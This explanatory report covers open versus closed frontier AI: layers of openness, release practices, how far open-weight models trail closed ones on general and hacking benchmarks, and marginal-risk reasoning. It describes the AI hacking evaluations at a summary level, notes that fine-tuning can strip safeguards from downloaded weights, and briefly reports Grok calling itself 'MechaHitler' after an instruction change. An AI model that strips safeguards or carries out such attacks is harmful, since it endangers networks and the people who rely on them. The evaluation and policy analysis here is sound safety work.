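# Open and Closed Frontier AI: Safety, Competition, and Who Decides Which Layers Stay Open

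## What can be open in an AI system, and to whom?

An AI model is open or closed depending on how much of it people outside the company that built it can obtain. The leading models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are closed. The companies keep them on their own servers or with hosts they choose, and everyone else uses them through a controlled service. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies, publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and change. A company can do both, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss for download and kept the rest of its range closed.

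People have argued over whether AI models should be open or closed since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The argument concerns safety, competition and the concentration of power. It is sharpest over frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time.

Calling an AI system "open" or "closed" leaves out a lot, because a system can be open in some parts and closed in others. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that steer Claude but withholds the model. DeepSeek released its R1 model without the data used to train it. A useful claim about openness has to specify which part of a system is open and who is able to use it.

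### What a downloader gets that a customer does not

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers start out close to random. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, checks how well it predicts the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions on thousands of specialised chips, the weights hold a compressed record of the patterns in the text, and the developer freezes them. Running the frozen model on new input, called inference, requires the weights, some code and suitable chips, but not the training data. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore has the product of the training run without having paid for it.

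Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to add safeguards that stop the model from helping people cause harm. Other people can also use it, for example to improve the model's Welsh or to remove the safeguards.

Customers of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's server through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The server adds the developer's instructions, may screen the request, runs the model, may screen the answer, records the exchange and charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. The developer can limit how fast a customer sends requests, close the account, or switch to a different version of the model overnight.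 Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, but they keep the altered weights on their own machines.

Someone who downloads a model carries out all of those steps alone, or skips some of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can then keep sensitive data on their own premises and fine-tune without restriction, that the version changes only when the user changes it, and that no outside supplier can cut off access. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model while it runs, which an ordinary API does not permit. The risks come from the same features. Nobody monitors a model on a private machine, and a user can bypass a content filter that sits in a separate piece of code by not running it.

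All of this requires hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. They fill 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard hardware of the period, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight chips for the compressed version and eleven for the original, or twelve if the model is to handle its longest permitted input, which takes another 123 gigabytes. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 a chip, the chips alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not including servers. Fine-tuning every weight takes 3.25 terabytes, the memory of about forty such chips, although methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less. Through a hosted service, the same model cost $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million tokens of output.

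Anyone may use a large open-weight model, but far fewer people have the means to run one privately. Renting chips by the hour narrows the gap. So does distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. A small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, for example, runs on a personal computer. Even so, in the developer survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other obstacle.

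### The eight components

Weights are one layer of the AI stack. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide the stack into eight components and argue that each has its own range from closed to open. They object that policymakers took the words "open" and "closed" from software, where openness depended on a single component, the source code. Anyone with the source code of the Linux operating system can read it, change it and rebuild the program, but someone with only the source code of an AI system has an untrained model and would still need the data and a great many chips to train it.

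The first layer is compute, which consists of chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Nvidia and Google design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, the Dutch firm ASML supplies essential equipment, and large cloud companies rent out computing capacity. Proprietary chips that tie developers to the maker's own software, as Nvidia's do, are at the closed end of the range. The open end would be a public computing service with few barriers to entry, but such services barely exist. Most developers rent compute, which falls between these two extremes.

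Publishers, social networks, hospitals, labelling firms and others control the data they gathered or bought. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is free to all, while the image collection ImageNet is free for non-commercial use only, and a hospital's records are off limits to nearly everyone. Even when a dataset is published, its compilers may have filtered it with models that outsiders cannot inspect.

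The developer controls the source code, which consists of the training code and the inference code that runs the finished model. Licences for this code follow long-standing software practice. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do nearly anything with the code, while "copyleft" licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the code of their main models private.

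The developer also decides whether to publish a model's weights. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Meta published Llama's, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and Meta's use policy forbids certain uses. DeepSeek published R1's weights and allows commercial use, modification and distillation.

System prompts are standing instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's messages. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, while OpenAI and Google keep most of theirs private. A few lines in a system prompt can drastically change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

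Nobel and colleagues use the category "operational control and records" for the filters and moderation tools around a running model and the documentation about it. The developer writes the documentation, and whoever runs the service holds the filters and the logs. Many developers publish a "model card", a summary of how they built and tested the model, but almost none publish usage logs or continuing performance figures.

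The application layer is the product people use, including the chat window, the memory of past conversations, and the connections to search engines and other tools. The product's seller, who may not be the model's developer, controls this layer. Applications range from closed products, whose owners decide which outside tools can connect, to software such as Open WebUI, a chat interface that anyone can host and modify.

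The human layer covers researchers, engineers and the contractors who rate model outputs for use in training. These contractors are often low-paid and often work in countries such as Kenya, India or the Philippines. Employers and immigration authorities largely control entry to the field. More openness here means more freedom to join the field, change jobs and publish, which is a looser sense of the word than in the other seven components. The layer is still included because employees at a leading lab know a good deal about training that isn't written down.

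Different laws apply to different components of an AI system. For example, export controls apply to chips and copyright applies to data. The components also constrain one another. If an open-weight model runs only on a few companies' chips, how open it is in practice depends largely on those companies. An open application built on a closed model has all of that model's limits.

Nobel and colleagues checked ten well-known models from eight developers against most of these components, using sources last accessed in early 2026. Six of the ten had public weights. Only one of those six, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, also came with its training code and some of its training data. All eight developers kept audit logs and performance metrics private for every model, even those released with everything needed to run them. Developers who market a model as open have mostly released only its weights and the code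 to run it.

### Open weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else about it stays private. "Open source" sets a higher bar, though companies and newspapers often use the two terms as if they were the same. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It rests on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Since nobody can exercise these freedoms without the right materials, the definition also requires three things of the developer:

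- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The third item caused the most argument. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, distinguishes four classes of data. A developer must share data that the law allows it to share. It must say where to find data that is publicly viewable or that others can obtain, if necessary for a fee. It must also describe any data it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, closely enough that, for example, another hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. The developer therefore does not have to release all the training data, and Nobel and colleagues overstate the requirement slightly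 when they list the definition as requiring data under a permissive licence.

Critics of this compromise hold that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a system without its training data. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on freely shareable data, while closed developers went on training on everything else. Both points seem right. Under the compromise, a model can meet the definition and still not be exactly reproducible. The definition may change, as the Initiative's new research programme will explore possible updates, according to its *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*.

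Few prominent models come near even this standard. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the AI definition requires. (Mozilla lists ten criteria beside this count, but they come from the older software definition, which has no data requirement.) Some models outside that group do meet the AI definition. When volunteers tested it on real systems before it was published, two models passed: Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

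A licence can also disqualify a model from counting as open. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, classifies current licences in the lecture *Open Language Models*. DeepSeek's models and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 carry the permissive MIT licence. Firms that sell access to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Requirements like these deny users the freedom to use a system without asking permission, however much data the developer discloses. Lambert adds that courts have tested few of them.

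The missing training data hardly matters to someone who wants to run a chatbot on a private server, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model saw the exam questions during training, or to a lab that wants to repeat the training with one ingredient changed. It also affects people who build on existing models, because use is concentrated in a small number of them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a figure from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. Everyone who builds on these models inherits choices about data that their developers never explained.

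### Degrees of release

The habit of describing AI openness in degrees goes back to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, looked at how developers had announced text, image and other generative systems between 2018 and 2022, and arranged the methods on a line with six levels:

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen this way.
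2. Gradual or staged release. The developer widens access in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, the smallest first.
3. Hosted access. People use the system through the developer's own interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. API access. Outside programs can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer tracks and limits use. GPT-3 began here.
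5. Downloadable. The weights are available, but the developer withholds other components, typically the training data.
6. Fully open. Everything is available, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model from a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers.

Towards the open end of the scale, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer can control less. Staged release fits the scale imperfectly because it is more a path through the levels than a level of its own. A single scale also cannot represent a company that closes its weights but publishes its system prompts, a case that the eight separate ranges of Nobel and colleagues cover.

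Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer can offer hosted, API or downloadable access to the public or only to approved people, whereas a fully open system is public by definition. Structured access means letting chosen people use or study a model under controls without giving them the weights, as when OpenAI let the UK's AI Safety Institute test its o1 model before launch. Limiting access to approved people works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw permission. It works badly for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague and the developer can't detect it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with a hosted version before the weights, but someone leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted version opened.

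Solaiman found that large companies were moving towards more closed releases up to 2022, with language models of under six billion weights mostly open and more powerful ones mostly closed. Size no longer predicts whether a model is open, since anyone could download Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion weights.

The table below compares three releases. The entries for Claude 4 and R1 come from the survey by Nobel and colleagues. The entries for Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, come from Lambert.

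| | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | R1 (DeepSeek) | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the gradient | Hosted and API access | Downloadable | Fully open |
| Weights | Private | Public | Public |
| Code to run the model | Private | Public | Public |
| Training code | Private | Private | Public |
| Training data | Private | Private | Public |
| Can an outsider keep and alter a copy? | No | Yes | Yes |
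| Can an outsider repeat the training? | No | No | Yes, with enough chips |

Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the last two columns, because the company publishes a good part of their data but not all of it.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open-weight model afterwards. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which has practical experience of the problem from making the GLM models. After release, a developer can take down the original page or put a stricter licence on the next version, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work.

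Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model, so it cannot spot abuse or trace it to a source. It cannot block a particular user. It also cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the host of a closed model can, because a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues point out that removing safeguards may take skill, but only one capable team needs to do it, because that team can post the altered model for people with no skill to download.

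Z.AI planned around this when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could have stopped the release at any earlier step.

A release cannot be undone, so a developer unsure whether a model is harmful has a reason to wait. If it keeps a harmless model closed for six months, it can still correct the mistake by publishing. But researchers and users go without the model in the meantime, and a rule of waiting until all doubt is gone would keep every model closed for good. A closed model can also leak, as Stable Diffusion did.

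The permanence of released weights can also help users. When a company retires a closed model, all its customers lose access to it on the same day, but a hospital with the weights on its own machines can keep running the version it tested.

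## How far do open models trail closed ones?

A hospital that keeps running the same open-weight model on its own machines usually has a weaker model than the best closed one available. Researchers mostly express the difference as a capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's performance. Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about two to seven months. The lag tends to be shorter on tests of general ability than on tests of hacking.

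### Counting back from a release

Calculating a lag takes a score that covers open and closed models alike, plus the date of each release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the same calculation as a formula:

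lag = D − T

Here D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model matched or exceeded its score.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so the lag between open and closed models was 64 days at release. No stronger open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Reports of a 64-day lag and a 93-day lag can therefore both be correct for the same model if they measure it on different dates.

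Amazon's Ergo, the leading open-weight model from the United States, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December, which made the lag 177 days by 3 December. The Chinese and American leaders were about three months apart. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so the lag shows no steady trend.

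A lag in days doesn't show how far the best closed model has since moved ahead. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can calculate how long open-weight models will take to reach 368 until one does.

### Estimates of about four months

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had put the lag at around three months in October 2025, so *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. According to Mozilla, the gap in scores had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September.

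Mozilla's own estimate, based on a different kind of data, is that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' pace, task length grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, in 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can at the same date.

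If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what Mozilla labels a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the gap had widened.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against fitting one continuous trend. They point out that developers work on a popular benchmark until most leading models do well on it, and it then no longer shows which models are better. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. In every era a closed lab jumped ahead, other labs worked out how, and the gap closed. Open models took about half as long to match the closed model that began each era as they had in the era before.

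Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective, but their result is consistent with a lag that stays near four months. By the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, closed labs have usually released a better one.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published its first public comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI tested them on narrow tasks and had them attack a simulated network.

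Each narrow task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with older ones. It rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 for an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

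The simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old closed model that was below the frontier in hacking.

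AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also much cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A full run on the range: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | about $46 |
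| A full run on the range: Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 |
| A task both always solved: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| A task both always solved: Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about seventy V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls. AISI also ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ.

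AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, since it has only a few ranges and a model may stall on one for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The results cover only hacking, and do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

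Kimi K3 came too late for that study. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and earns partial credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

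The gap was wider still for the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The strongest closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

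These results are preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much steadier than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but recorded no verified solves on the harder set of challenges.

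Closed models then improved quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy is a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test had no defenders, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

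A week later AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the strongest open-weight model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges that have better security than the older ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, a lag of about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability available to anyone had risen. Epoch's separate index of hacking ability gave a slightly longer lag in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based that figure on GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on the index.

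### Why the measurements disagree

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models on a general index and about five months behind on hacking. GLM-5.2's lag also differs between general ability and hacking, and more people have tested that model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds to the tests above by comparing it with earlier closed models, both overall and on hacking alone.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
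|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| The Last Ones, AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Some benchmarks are now too easy to show a difference. On one set of advanced high school mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5. Others have been public for years, so their questions and answers may be in the models' training data. CAISI also has its own unpublished software test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on a well-known public coding benchmark and by 36 on the private test. The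 two tests involve different kinds of work, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and on CAISI's private test it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

An average can also hide large differences between skills. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a public website-building ranking but clearly trailed Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. When testers hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Most of the scores Mozilla collected come from the companies selling the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

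Small differences in reliability barely show on short tasks but compound over long ones. If an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its attempts, and a model that manages 95% will finish about 19%. In real attacks, a model can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others. Compounding still helps explain how GLM-5.2 could equal Opus 4.6 on separate tasks and fall behind it on the range.

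Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's ability. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the length of task that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could retry its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.AI, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who prepares one model more carefully than another can therefore move the lag by months. But more effort does not always change the comparison. When AISI repeated its narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens each, the open models matched the same closed ones as before.

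The government institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is the right comparison for predicting what open models will later be able to do. But a criminal choosing a tool today would compare an open-weight model with the public version of a closed model, which has its safeguards on, and the gap in usable hacking ability between those two is smaller.

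Finally, public indexes leave out models that nobody outside the lab can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In August 2026 OpenAI was already testing the unreleased Astra and could not rule out that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A lag calculated from release dates counts Astra only from September. Holding a model back therefore shortens the published lag without bringing open developers any closer. Open developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October before publishing its weights.

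### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Security teams with access to a closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can get the same capability, without the safeguards, from an open-weight model.

The time available to defenders differs somewhat from the published lag. It starts when they get access to the closed model, which may be before or after its public release. It ends when an open-weight model is good enough for a particular attack, which can happen before the model matches the closed one's average score. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. Kimi K3 was far less reliable, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success.

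If the lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation from a few models, and a jump as large as Astra's could take longer to match. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

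A few months is a short time for this kind of work, since a fix protects people only once they have installed it. Software makers often publish a correction to their source code before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In October, a large number of newly disclosed critical flaws strained cyber responders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees this strain as a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs, but expects the number of disclosures to take a long time to level off.

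The lag could grow because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have fewer chips to train on. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The lag would also grow if more open developers tested their models for longer before publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, or stopped publishing them.

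Other developments could shorten the lag. Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the further training that follows the initial run on text. If post-training alone can produce large gains, a developer can partly catch up without paying for a new base model. Distillation from closed models may also help.

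When the frontier speeds up, open models would fall further behind in ability even if their lag in time stayed the same. On Epoch's index, the score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

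## How much extra harm does releasing weights make possible?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. An open-weight model that trails the frontier by five months can still help someone break into a hospital's network, but that person might have managed as well with a search engine, an older open-weight model or an account with a closed one. The evidence for marginal harm is strong for sexual images, growing for hacking, and still thin for biological weapons, where the damage could be greatest.

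### The test and its first results

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a test. Most of them worked at universities, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all have a stake in open release. They objected that studies of open models often reported what a model could do without comparing it to what was possible before. One study, for example, had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but anyone could find the same information on the internet.

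The test has six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
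5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step needs a point of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including the technology people already use and the same model offered only through an API. An analyst who chooses the API comparison has to check how well the API's safeguards work rather than assume they work.

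Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to cloned voices, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The dangers described in those six may still be real, but the studies alone did not show that open models made them worse.

The group then assessed two threats itself. It judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers had used such software for years, nobody had evidence of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders could run the same models with better access to their own systems. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 of them. Open image models added to the risk because people could adapt them to a particular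 victim and share the adapted model with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or phone, where no company could refuse the request.

The judgement on images has held up, but the one on hacking needs redoing. In August 2026, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company trained the model for this by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that outside testers had already found the older GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. The low rating also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They still have it, but only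 for the four to seven months by which open models trail on hacking.

Kapoor and colleagues state that their test can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits, or measure what people lose when a developer holds a model back. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Calculating the difference

The test comes down to a subtraction:

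marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 20 successful attacks a year on hospitals and each does $5 million of damage, so expected harm without the release is $100 million a year. After a developer publishes a new model, attackers succeed four more times a year, but hospitals use the model to stop two attacks that would otherwise have worked. That leaves 22 attacks and $110 million of damage, so the marginal risk of the release is $10 million a year.

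If the hospitals had stopped six attacks instead of two, the total would have fallen to 18 and the marginal risk would have been minus $10 million. A release can reduce harm, and an assessment based only on attackers' gains will not show this. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

The answer also depends on what "without it" means. If a world with no AI models at all would have had only 12 attacks a year, the same 22 attacks represent an extra $50 million. That figure measures the effect of AI, while the $10 million figure measures the effect of this release. Both subtractions are correct, but a developer that wants to publish has a reason to choose the smaller figure and an opponent the larger one.

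If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in three months regardless, holding this one back prevents only three months of the extra harm, or $2.5 million. A developer can honestly make this argument about almost any model that isn't the best in its class.

### Five small steps

The main objection to marginal risk is that every release changes the starting point for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers release models one after another, each model raises expected harm by 10% over the last, and each developer will release any model that adds less than $15 million a year in expected harm.

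| Release | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100.0m | $110.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Second | $110.0m | $121.0m | $11.0m | $21.0m |
| Third | $121.0m | $133.1m | $12.1m | $33.1m |
| Fourth | $133.1m | $146.4m | $13.3m | $46.4m |
| Fifth | $146.4m | $161.1m | $14.6m | $61.1m |

Every developer passes its own test, but together they add about $61 million a year in harm, four times what any of them would have accepted as a single increase.

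Hacking ability followed a similar pattern in 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on better-defended networks. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would have shown moderate improvements, but the change over five months was large.

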